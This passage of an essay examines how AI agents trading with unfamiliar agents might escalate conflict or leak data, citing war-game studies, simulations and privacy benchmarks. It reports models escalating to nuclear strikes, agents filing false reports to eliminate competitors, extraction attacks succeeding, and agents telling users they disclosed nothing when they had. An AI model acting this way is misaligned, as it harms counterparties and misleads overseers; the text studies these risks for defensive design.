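Dam's main example is the one most favourable to striking, a neighbour that is known to attack in every later step. The agent survives a quiet step with probability 0.9, the neighbour's attack succeeds 99% of the time, and the agent's own strike succeeds 90% of the time. Over two later steps, an agent that does nothing can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.01 steps, or 1.91. One that strikes can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.73, or 2.63. So *m* is about 0.722, *a*(*n* − 1) is 0.9, and the threshold is 0.722/1.622, or 0.445. Longer horizons give these thresholds:

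| Later steps | Threshold | Threshold if no unobserved agent would help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

Over two hundred steps, even a 4% chance that somebody unobserved will act is enough to undermine the case for striking a known aggressor. The right-hand column shows that the threshold falls this steeply only when help is possible, and hardly moves when nobody would help. Without help, the agent has a 10% chance of dying in every step, so a successful strike cannot gain it more than about eight steps, however long the horizon is. A protector that made it almost immortal could add 179 steps. Weaker help still lowers the threshold. By Dam's formula, a protector that could raise the agent's chance of surviving a quiet step only to 0.95 would bring the threshold over two hundred steps down to about 0.30. Dam does not model who would help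 a stranger or why.

Dam writes that the results "recommend no course", so they should not be read as an argument for peace. Striking can still be the right choice when the probability is above the threshold, but the case for it then needs some assumption about the undetected agents. The case for cooperation needs one too. With a partner known to cooperate in return, collaborating is sure to beat neither striking nor collaborating over sixty later steps only while *w* is at most 0.459.

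An unobserved enemy can even make striking safer than doing nothing. In another of Dam's examples, striking reveals the agent to a weak attacker, which attacks before a strong attacker already on its way. The strong attacker is then less likely to find the agent alive, so it goes elsewhere. The agent expects to survive for 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

The marketplace operator investigates every report, so a third party is almost certain to act. The purchasing agent is therefore well above Dam's threshold and should not base its decision on the supplier alone. Unlike a civilisation, it can find out a good deal about the third party. If the marketplace has a rule that it closes the accounts of companies that file false reports, the agent has the kind of assumption that Dam's theorem requires, and that assumption is a reason to hold off.

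### Would AI agents fall into the trap?

Striking first makes sense only if it weakens the other side's attack. In the marketplace table, an agent that expects a strike gets a payoff *v* of 2 by striking too and 0 by holding off. Holding off is better whenever *s* is below 1/(1 + *v*), which is 1/3 when *v* is 2 and 1/2 when *v* is 1. If striking gives no protection at all, *v* is 0, and fear is never a reason to strike.

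Most strikes between AI agents probably protect very little. If the purchasing agent gets a swindler's agent blocked, the swindler can start another under a new name. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg makes a similar point about planets. A missile fired at Mars would take months to arrive, giving the target time to move, and a civilisation that has spread out is hard to hit. Distance doesn't protect AI agents, since a message arrives within a second, but easily made copies protect a swindler much as dispersal protects a civilisation.

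An honest supplier is easier to hurt because it has one name and a reputation attached to it. That makes rules like the marketplace's dangerous, because suspending whoever is reported first gives even companies that prefer peace a reason to report first. The marketplace could remove most of the danger by letting both companies trade until it has looked at the evidence. A company can also reduce the danger alone by requiring a person to approve its agent's reports. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for them, because otherwise they cannot do business.

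Fear of being caught can also prevent a strike. If an agent that strikes is identified with probability *t* and then receives a penalty *k*, holding off in the original table is better when *s* is below (1 + *tk*)/3. With a one-in-four chance of being identified and a penalty of 4, this limit doubles to 2/3. Once the expected penalty *tk* reaches 2, a friendly agent has nothing to gain from striking, however afraid it is. Such a penalty is realistic on a marketplace that verifies its members. On the open internet, where an agent can change its name at will, the chance of identifying it may be nearer 1%, and the penalty would have to be 200, or fifty times the value of the deal, to reach the same expected penalty.

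Janne Korhonen argued in 2013 that uncertainty of this sort would deter aliens as well. An attacker has to identify its target, hit it, destroy it completely and escape punishment by everyone else. Korhonen's formula, which Dam quotes, implies that an attacker 95% sure of each of these still faces a 19% chance of punishment.

Tracing works badly when a third party wants the two agents to fight. Baliga and Sjöström show that a provocateur can make conflict more likely merely by talking. A competitor of the supplier could write to the purchasing agent, under a false name, that the supplier is about to report it. If this message raises the agent's estimate of *s* from 0.2 to 0.35, the agent strikes a friendly supplier, and the marketplace traces the strike to the bicycle company instead of the competitor. The agent should therefore treat an unsigned warning as a claim by somebody with unknown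 motives, and pass it to the manager before acting on it.

The largest difference between the agents and the civilisations is that an agent can usually walk away, while a civilisation whose location is known cannot move and has to live with the other's decision. The bicycle company can refuse to deal and keep buying its brackets at $4.00. Suppose refusing is worth 3 whatever the stranger does. Striking is worth 3 − *s*, which is never more than 3, so a frightened agent should refuse rather than strike.

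Fear can still spread, because every friendly agent that refuses makes negotiating a little less worthwhile for the rest. With 20% of strangers hostile, negotiating stops being worthwhile once more than a quarter of the friendly agents refuse. But if they all refuse, each still gets 3, compared with 3.2 if they all negotiate. In the version without refusal, fear brought them down to 2. The bicycle company is therefore more likely to miss out on a good supplier than to end up in conflict with one.

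This holds only while refusing is safe. Once the purchasing agent has sent the drawings, the stranger can misuse them whether or not the agent keeps talking. If refusing is then worth only 1, a frightened agent does better by striking, which is worth at least 2, so fear can again lead to conflict. An agent that discloses a little at a time can safely walk away for longer.

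## Do AI agents escalate when they distrust each other?

Comparing payoffs shows when fear would give two peaceful agents reason to attack each other, but agents that run on language models may not act on that reasoning. Most of the evidence on how they behave comes from war games, where attacking means launching a missile rather than reporting another agent to a marketplace. The models usually escalated in these games, but how far depended heavily on the rules and the wording.

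### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The briefings gave each leader reason to distrust the other. One leader read that its opponent was unpredictable and had a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, and the other read that it faced an imperialist power whose leader was obsessed with credibility.

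In every turn, each model assessed the situation and the opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a signal announcing what it would do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once and saw each other's signals only after the turn, so a signal could build or ruin a reputation but could not calm the opponent before it acted.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident.

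| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic strikes | Games with full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one game (95%). That figure may be slightly too high, because Payne counts every action ranked at or above a tactical strike, including threats against cities. Only Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action.

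No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Payne concludes that none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, although 45 times (about 7% of all choices) a model pulled its forces back to where they had started. The rules explain some of this. Territory went to whichever side had escalated further, and some models were told that backing down would make allies defect, so a model that refused to concede may simply have understood the game.

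### Threats, reputations and deadlines

Payne also concludes that threats more often provoke counter-escalation than compliance. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated in the next turn after 27% of them and held steady or escalated after the other 73%. Threats therefore seldom worked, but because the 73% includes opponents that held steady, it doesn't show that threats usually made things worse. The result also mostly reflects how opponents responded to GPT-5.2, which made 241 of the threats and often failed to act on them.

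The claim that high mutual credibility speeds conflict up has weaker support. It rests on the three games in which a model played itself:

| Players | Credibility | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High on both sides | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High on both sides | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low on both sides | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

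The two copies of GPT-5.2 believed each other as much as the two copies of Claude did, yet they never went beyond nuclear signalling. The least credible pair reached the nuclear level first. One of the three games fits the claim, and the scenarios also differed. What an agent is credible about probably matters more. Opponents believed that GPT-5.2 would show restraint and took advantage of it, and GPT-5.2 lost all four games it played against other models without a deadline.

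GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. It won 75% of the games with a deadline. When it was losing a contest for mining rights on the last turn, it reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" and launched a tactical strike. The deadline may not be the only cause of the difference, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming briefings. According to one briefing, the side that hesitated faced total annihilation.

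Schelling distinguished fear based on calculation from fear driven by nervousness. The models' behaviour in these games looks more like calculation, because GPT-5.2, at least, escalated most when waiting would have meant defeat.

### The same choice without an opponent

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models without an opponent in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a real state. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. They varied the state and the wording and repeated every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

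Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Payne found a similar gap between signalling, which occurred in every game, and full-scale war, which was rare. Pressure also affected models' choices in both studies. When Jensen and colleagues told the models that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options 4.2 percentage points more often and DeepSeek 8.3 points more often. Five of the eight models showed no significant change.

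The studies differ most on actual nuclear use, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both. Part of the difference arises because Payne counts games with any nuclear use, and an average game had about 16 turns with two decisions in each. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, roughly 47% of games would include it. That leaves about half of Payne's 95% unexplained. The most likely causes are an opponent that retaliates, deadlines, and rules that penalize restraint, none of which existed in the benchmark.

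The models' answers in the benchmark were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and 24% of the time the same model recommended nuclear threats or use in some answers to a prompt but not others. The models made such recommendations 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that differences between countries may be strategically appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

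Earlier studies raised similar concerns. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), all five models escalated at first and none de-escalated significantly later. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a US-China war game. In *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024), models ran alien civilizations that could hide, fight or collaborate. Each civilization had a pacifist, militarist or isolationist worldview, and a second model rejected decisions that did not fit it, so an attack by a militarist civilization is weak evidence of the model's own tendencies.

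### Agents that compete for customers

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied situations much closer to the bicycle company's. Their agents advertised products on a social network, ran competing chatbot services, or fished in a shared lake. All had rules to follow and could report one another for breaking them. Half of the agents in each simulation were bad actors, either trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations or instructed to win at all costs.

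At first, a single report permanently removed the reported agent. This is a harsher form of the marketplace rule that made friendly agents strike from fear. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, the trained bad agents used this rule for gain by filing false reports against competitors, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. One agent reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A marketplace that punishes before investigating therefore tempts agents that feel safe as well as frightened ones. In the fishing simulation, the trained bad agents reported mostly real offenders, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

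Ye and Steinhardt also used a language model to classify each agent's private messages as mostly hostile, mostly friendly coordination, or mixed. A message was hostile if it threatened or attacked another agent, used the rules against it, or deceived someone to gain an advantage. Some agents threatened to report a competitor, asked others to report a third agent, or gave a rival chatbot misleading advice to spoil its answer. Such messages were rare, but Ye and Steinhardt report no rates for them and did not test whether anything reduces them.

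The interventions they did test targeted rule-breaking and false reports. The scores below come from simulations with the trained bad agents and compare how fast each mechanism removed bad agents with how fast it removed good ones. A score of 1 is no better than chance.

| What happens after a report | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is out at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
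| A small model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| The same check, and a false report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reports carry weight according to the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters did worse than chance in the chatbot simulation, because honest agents make mistakes and so does the model that checks them. The mechanism with growing penalties is gentler and was the most reliable overall. It gives an agent with *v* accurate and *f* false reports a reputation of

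(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3*f*(*f* + 1)/2).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. One false report lowers it to 1/3, and the agent needs six accurate reports to get back to 2/3. After two false reports, it needs 18. An agent that files 100 reports and wants to keep its starting reputation can include only 5 false ones, compared with 14 if each false report took only six accurate ones to offset.

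This protection depends on agents keeping their names. A new agent's report carries enough weight to trigger a check, so a swindler can escape a bad reputation by registering again under a new name. The simulations included no new agents, so they did not test this.

Moltbook provides some evidence of hostility among deployed agents. Ye and Steinhardt cite a 2026 risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam that found agents there posting manipulative content to win votes, and 10a Labs found that a small share of posts were malicious. Neither finding shows whether other agents responded to hostile posts with hostility. Escalation takes several turns, and most exchanges on Moltbook are probably too short for it.

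### From war games to brackets

The models in the war games were playing characters. Payne described one leader as cunning, dramatic and unpredictable, and Gemini, in that role, wrote that it could not let a challenger dictate terms. The bicycle company's agent has no such character unless its principal gives it one, which some principals might do by telling an agent to win at all costs. When Ye and Steinhardt gave agents similar instructions in the fishing simulation, false reports got most agents removed within three rounds.

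In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked models about a real war in the Middle East as it unfolded, giving them only the news available at each point. The models were only analysing the conflict, so they had no side to defend. They first predicted rapid containment, and were more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous political signals among many actors. A purchasing agent deciding whether a supplier's odd message is hostile also has to interpret an ambiguous signal, though on a much smaller scale.

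Forced choices also limit the comparison. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to some escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of the time. They mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, so the original list had not badly distorted their answers. But neither study let a model end the conversation and buy elsewhere, as the purchasing agent can at almost any time.

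Small changes to the wording or the settings can also change the results a good deal. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the war game by Rivera and colleagues with a small open model from Mistral. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by 48%. They tested only one model, and it still escalated somewhat. But if fewer than 50 extra words can lower escalation that much, a war game's escalation rate is not a reliable forecast for agents in trade.

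The stakes are also much lower than in the war games. The bracket order is worth $160,000 at the current price, and losing the cheaper offer costs the company $20,000 but doesn't threaten its survival. Lower stakes give an agent less reason to attack out of desperation, but they may also make it less careful, because filing a false fraud report is a much easier step to take than launching a nuclear strike. We can't tell from the war games which effect is larger.

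Deadlines and accidents in Payne's simulation have close counterparts in trade. A stranger can invent a deadline just by writing that the offer ends at noon. A payment that fails because of a bank error looks like fraud to the supplier's agent, just as an accidental escalation looked deliberate to the other side in the simulation.

### Limits on retaliation

The bicycle company cannot predict from these studies how its agent will react to a provocation, and the same agent may react differently the next time. It is safer to have the harness limit what the agent can do.

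Suppose a stranger answers every hostile act with one that is twice as severe. If the purchasing agent does the same, the tenth act is 512 times as severe as the first. If the agent's replies are never more than 40% as severe as what it received, each full round multiplies the severity by 0.8 and the conflict fades. The company can therefore stop this kind of spiral alone. (It cannot stop a stranger that means to attack whatever the agent does, but retaliating would seldom stop that stranger either.)

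A simple way to apply such a cap is to let the agent protect itself but not punish the other agent. Without asking anyone, it may stop replying, withhold information, hold back a payment or end the negotiation. It is not allowed to report the other agent, accuse it in public or try to have it blocked. It should not make threats either, because they rarely made an opponent back down. An agent under this cap is less exposed than GPT-5.2 was when opponents exploited its restraint, because it can end the negotiation, while GPT-5.2 had no way to leave the game.

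The harness should impose a pause before any action on the forbidden list. Time alone does not calm a model as it might calm an angry person. Every model in Payne's simulation had to reflect before acting, yet Claude once wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" and threatened the opponent's cities in the same turn. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that reflection helps more when the instructions direct it at de-escalation. Better still, the agent can use the pause to learn something, for example by asking the bank why a payment failed or asking the supplier what it meant. A deadline set by the stranger should not shorten the pause. Waiting usually does little harm, because the protective steps are already in place.

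After the pause, the case should go to the manager, even if the harness asks the model the same question five times and all the answers agree. Consistent answers are not necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on the benchmark's escalation prompts, and it also chose nuclear use most often. Disagreement is more useful as a warning, and the harness can show the manager the conflicting answers along with the stranger's original messages.

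Reviewing only retaliation is a manageable amount of work, unlike approving every reply. If the agent would retaliate against 1% of 2,000 strangers a day, the manager has 20 cases to read, which takes 40 minutes at two minutes each. On a marketplace with growing penalties, the review also protects the company's standing, because the company needs at least six accurate reports to make up for each false one.

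## What does an agent give away by talking?

An agent that never retaliates can still hurt its principal by what it says. The bicycle company's agent has to tell strangers something to get cheaper brackets, and they can infer more from a short exchange than it tells them.

### What a first exchange can reveal

| What the stranger learns | How the agent gives it away | What a hostile stranger could do with it |
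|---|---|---|
| That the agent exists | It sends any reply, even a refusal | Keep writing to the address, or sell it to others |
| Whom it serves | It signs with the company's name or uses its email domain | Pose as one of the company's known suppliers |
| What it can do | It mentions that it can pay small invoices itself | Send false invoices just below the limit for human approval |
| Its instructions | It explains why it must refuse something | Word the next request, or a planted instruction, to fit an exception |
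| Its principal's private data | It answers a question in more detail than necessary | Sell the drawings to a competitor |
| Its limits in bargaining | It states them, or its offers follow a pattern | Hold out for the highest price the company would pay |

Even an honest stranger can use some of this. Suppose a real supplier would accept $3.50 a bracket. If it learns that the company now pays $4.00, it can ask for $3.95, and the company saves $2,000 on the order instead of $20,000.

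An agent can reveal its limit without stating it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists as clues how quickly the agent replies, how large its concessions are, how they change over time, and how many rounds pass before its offers settle. If the purchasing agent bids $3.40, $3.80, $4.00 and $4.10, each increase is half the one before. A stranger can work out that the bids are approaching $4.20, the agent's limit.

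It is less clear how much an agent loses when the other side knows its limit, meaning the worst price it would accept. Game theory predicts that the better-informed side takes most of the gain from a deal, but *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found the opposite. In its experiments, copies of five models haggled over cheap groceries. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, the buyer still got 58% to 70% of the gain. Uninformed agents made bold opening offers, while informed ones opened more softly and conceded more.

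This weakness of the models is not a protection to rely on. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its profit, it bargained better but less honestly. Newer models also differ widely. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model bargain, and scored an equal split as 1 and a failure to agree as 0. When the agents knew only that a deal was possible, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 both averaged 0.71. When they learned each other's exact limits, GPT-6 Sol's average rose to 0.83 and Grok 4.7's fell to 0.17. The bicycle company doesn't know which model a stranger uses, so it should keep its ceiling secret.

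### Who may know what

An agent that shared nothing would protect the company but couldn't get it any brackets. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a test for what to share. Under this theory, sharing information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) lists the five things that matter: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared.

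Suppose an outside designer gave the bicycle company drawings so that the company could have the brackets made. The purchasing agent respects those terms if it sends the drawings to a manufacturer that will use them only to prepare a quote. Sending them is wrong if the recipient is a competitor, or a manufacturer that may also make the part for other customers. The price the company pays now comes from a contract with its current supplier, which would not expect a rival to see it.

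The level of detail matters too. Staab and colleagues describe an agent that took a customs broker's broad request for technical specifications as permission to send a secret formula. The bracket supplier's request for "the technical drawings" is just as broad, but the supplier needs only the drawing of the bracket, not of the whole bicycle frame. In Hylak's household example, a flatmate's agent may ask whether someone has recently bought dish soap, but not what their most embarrassing purchase was, although both answers are in the same order history.

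Contextual integrity is harder to apply in a first encounter because it assumes the recipient's role is known. A request for drawings is normal from a manufacturer but improper from a competitor posing as one. The purchasing agent can use the theory to work out what a real supplier may see, but it still has to estimate how likely the stranger is to be one.

### How much agents leak

Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested in *Loose Lips* whether agents follow such norms when nobody is attacking them. They gave each agent the memories of an invented person, averaging 147 facts, and a task such as negotiating with a landlord. They paired each of ten people with nine possible partners on 49 tasks, which made 4,410 dialogues. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, played the agent that opens the conversation.

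Sharma and colleagues measured completeness, the share of the necessary facts that the agent passed on, and leakage, the share of the inappropriate ones that it revealed. Agents that did better on the first did worse on the second:

| Opening agent | Completeness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 45.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 0.8% |

They conclude that more capable models leak more, where "more capable" means completing more of the task rather than being larger. The two smallest Qwen models leaked more than the largest one, but the larger Llama model leaked more than the smaller one.

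Longer conversations were riskier for some models. Without any privacy instruction, Qwen3 4B Thinking leaked about 1.6% of the facts that were inappropriate to share in one-turn conversations and 4.9% in six-turn ones, while Qwen3 8B Thinking leaked the same amount at both lengths. Almost every model leaked most in its first or second turn, so the opening messages need the most care. The choice of partner made hardly any difference, which suggests that the agents leaked most of it without being asked.

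A partner that tries to extract private data can get far more. In the experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, the service provider's agent also made 611 attempts to extract private information. In the travel tasks, 56% of these attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, which had resisted nearly all attempts to make it do something unauthorised, and 89% succeeded against GPT-5. The agents often gave exact details when a summary would have been enough. For example, they told the estate agent who visits the user and how often, when they only needed to say that the home should have a guest room.

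Bargaining adds pressure to reveal private facts, because they can help to close the deal. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 negotiations of up to ten rounds among three to seven agents, each with secrets that bear on the outcome. In one, an agent playing an energy commissioner was supposed to hide that a large new project made an agreement urgent, but revealed this to another negotiator. In half of the experiment the agents had to work out what was private, and in the other half their instructions listed it and set penalties for revealing it.

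| Model | Secrets leaked without a list | Secrets leaked with a list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

Most of these leaks were hints rather than full statements, but a seller often needs only a hint of urgency. The small effect of the list is more worrying, and general instructions do no better. When Staab and colleagues told three models to preserve the user's privacy, the share of steps without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for one model it fell. Sharma and colleagues had more success with a prompt that made the agent consider who was sending what to whom and for which task. In six-turn conversations, the prompt cut leakage by 43% for Qwen3 4B Thinking, but by only 16% for Qwen3 8B Thinking and not at all for Llama 3.1 8B.

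### Leaks inside the company

The purchasing agent may also pass data to other agents in its own company. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) ran 1,000 office scenarios in which one agent delegated work to another. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive items, and the task required only three of them. Across five models from 2024, the final answer contained an unnecessary sensitive item in 27.2% of runs, while the messages between the agents contained one in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs the leak appeared only in those messages, so a manager who read just the final answers would have missed it.

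El Yagoubi and colleagues count an internal message as a leak, which is a strict standard because the data has not yet reached a stranger. But the message gives more agents access to the drawings, and any of them may answer the next stranger. In a smaller test, the models also sent sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. So if the purchasing agent looks up a stranger in an outside directory, it might tell the directory's operator about the order.

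### Do newer models keep secrets better?

Some agents keep private information to themselves, but none does so reliably. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 936 office tasks, such as updating a hiring manager on a candidate whose file also contained a background check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra leaked something in 32.5% to 45.0% of tasks, depending on the software around the model, while Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 94.4%. All of them completed at least 95% of the tasks, so agents don't have to leak information to get the work done. These rates are higher than in ordinary work, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another model had already leaked.

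The agents were better at protecting data that looks secret. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details but 76.5% of booking details. A yearly order volume looks more like a booking detail than a card number, so the bicycle company should expect its agent to be careless with it unless the harness prevents this.

A model's rank in one test is also a poor guide to its rank in another. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked most in the test by Guo and colleagues but least among the six models that Staab and colleagues compared, where it avoided leaks in 89.5% of steps. Gemini models wrote and judged the second test, which may have helped. The model still completed only 53% of that test's task sequences without a leak, because each sequence has about six steps and the small risk at each one adds up. Both tests used a single agent working with email and other apps, so they are only indirect evidence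 about conversations with unfamiliar agents.

A manager can't rely on an agent to say whether it has leaked private information. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 4,663 sessions in which web-browsing agents had leaked private facts. In 34.5% of them, the agent told its user that it had disclosed nothing.

### What silence suggests

Silence is informative too, although these results seem to favour saying as little as possible. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that a customer who hears nothing about a product's quality will assume the worst, because a seller with good news would have shared it.

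The same can happen to a buyer. Suppose a supplier gives better prices for larger orders and knows that its buyers need 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 or 40,000 brackets, all equally likely. If every buyer kept quiet, the supplier would expect an order of 25,000. Buyers that need 30,000 or 40,000 would therefore prove how many they need to get a better price. The supplier would then expect an order of 15,000 from a silent buyer, so buyers that need 20,000 would speak up as well. In the end, only the smallest buyers have nothing to gain by speaking, and the supplier quotes every silent buyer the price for 10,000. Economists call this process unraveling.

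This depends on several conditions, one of which is that the buyer can prove what it says. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) points out that a sender cannot prove good news by cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind no one. The purchasing agent's statement that it needs 40,000 brackets proves nothing, since a smaller buyer could write the same. Past invoices would be better evidence, and some cryptographic proofs can confirm a single fact without showing the documents behind it.

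Unraveling also requires the supplier to know that the buyer has the proof. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), it fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and nobody can prove that they have none. Suppose half of all purchasing agents have no access to their company's volume. Agents with access still reveal volumes of 30,000 or 40,000. The silent group is then all the agents without access, plus those that know they need 10,000 or 20,000, and its average is about 21,700. A buyer that needs 20,000 therefore does better by staying silent. A silent agent looks much less suspicious if companies commonly keep such data from their agents.

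Disclosure costs can also prevent unraveling, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that unraveling can still occur unless the costs are large enough to offset the benefits of disclosure. The bicycle company loses little by revealing its volume, but its drawings could cost it tens of thousands of dollars in the wrong hands. A supplier therefore learns little when a buyer refuses to send drawings to a stranger, because a sensible buyer of any size would refuse.

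Finally, the supplier's response must depend closely on what it believes. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that otherwise, some withholding can persist. If the supplier has only two price lists, one for orders below 25,000 and one for those above, a buyer that needs 20,000 gains nothing by distinguishing itself from one that needs 10,000.

So an agent is under the most pressure to share good news that does little harm to reveal and is easy to prove. This often includes its company's name, which an honest buyer can usually confirm. An agent that hides the name looks like a competitor collecting prices.

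### One item at a time

Staged disclosure is a way to speak without giving everything away at once. The agent releases each item only after the other side has given something of like value. For the bicycle company, the stages might look like this:

| The supplier first gives | The company then gives | The company's loss if the stranger is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Its name and entry in the company register | The alloy and the rough size of the bracket | $5,000 |
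| Its prices for similar brackets | The approximate yearly volume | $10,000 |
| A sample bracket | A simplified drawing | $20,000 |
| A signed confidentiality agreement | The full drawing | $45,000 |

The losses are invented and add up to $80,000, the cost of full disclosure to a hostile stranger in the earlier example. Suppose friendly suppliers meet every demand, while a hostile stranger has a 1/2 chance of failing each one and gives up after its first failure. The hostile stranger then gets the first item with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and the full drawing with probability 1/16. The average loss to a hostile stranger falls from $80,000 to about $10,300.

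Suppose also that delays reduce the gain from a friendly supplier from $20,000 to $18,000. With *p* as the probability that the stranger is friendly, staged disclosure is worth

18,000*p* − 10,300(1 − *p*).

Staged disclosure is better than a minimal answer when *p* is above about 0.64, and better than full disclosure when *p* is below about 0.97. At 0.8, staged disclosure earns $12,300 on average, a minimal answer earns $11,000 and full disclosure earns nothing. The stages also test the stranger, since one that has met all four demands is friendly with a probability of about 0.985.

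This result depends on the demands being independent. If a swindler who can fake one of them can fake all four, it gets everything half the time. Staged disclosure is then worth only $6,400, and the minimal answer is better. What the stranger gives must also cost something to produce. A competitor's agent can invent a price list for nothing, but someone has to make or buy a sample bracket.

Once the stranger has the full drawing, it has nothing more to gain from exchanging information. The company should therefore place the order last, because a real supplier still wants the sale and has a reason to keep its word.

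Language models may not be good at managing staged disclosure themselves. The attacks that Gomaa and colleagues studied usually came after the two agents had begun to cooperate, when a further request seemed natural, and staged disclosure is a series of such requests. The harness should therefore hold the drawings and release each one only when it can confirm that the condition is met, for example that a signed agreement is on file.

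### Keeping data out of reach

Some facts never need to be disclosed, and the surest way to stop an agent from revealing them is not to give them to it. Staab and colleagues describe an earlier system, AirGapAgent, that, before an agent talks to outsiders, restricts it to the data its task requires. In one condition of *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), 15 customer-service agents had only a restricted lookup for checking a customer's street, and none leaked a full value from a customer's record.

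The purchasing agent could get a similar lookup for the current price. It would submit a supplier's quote, and the harness would answer only whether the quote is lower than what the company pays now. But if the agent passes on the answers, a stranger can work out the price by adjusting its quote to halve the possible range each time. If the range starts at one dollar, seven answers are enough to find the price to the cent, so the harness should also limit the number of comparisons for each stranger.

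The ceiling of $4.20 is harder to hide. Erdogan and colleagues note that an agent needs to know its principal's limit to decide when to accept an offer and when to walk away. But the harness can make part of that decision by approving or rejecting each bid. An agent that doesn't know the ceiling can't reveal it by making smaller and smaller concessions as its bids approach the limit.

Agents that withhold data finish fewer tasks. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that removed unnecessary sensitive items from messages between agents. It cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some tasks required agents to share sensitive data. Staab and colleagues' planning system instead has the model reason about each disclosure in advance, which reduced the number of steps with a leak by 53% to 80%. However, nothing forces the agent to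 follow the plan, and with GPT-5.4 the system consulted the user in 89% of steps.

Hylak expects limits in the harness to fail as agents talk more, because users will tire of permission requests and switch them off. Agents would then have to learn something like social skills. That is plausible for flatmates, whose questions nobody can list in advance. But a purchasing agent has only a few secrets that matter, and its company can decide how to handle each one before any unfamiliar agent makes contact. The harness can always block the agent from sharing the present price and the ceiling. The company needs the stages for the drawing of the bracket, because no supplier can quote without it.

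## When should an agent believe a claim of peaceful intent?

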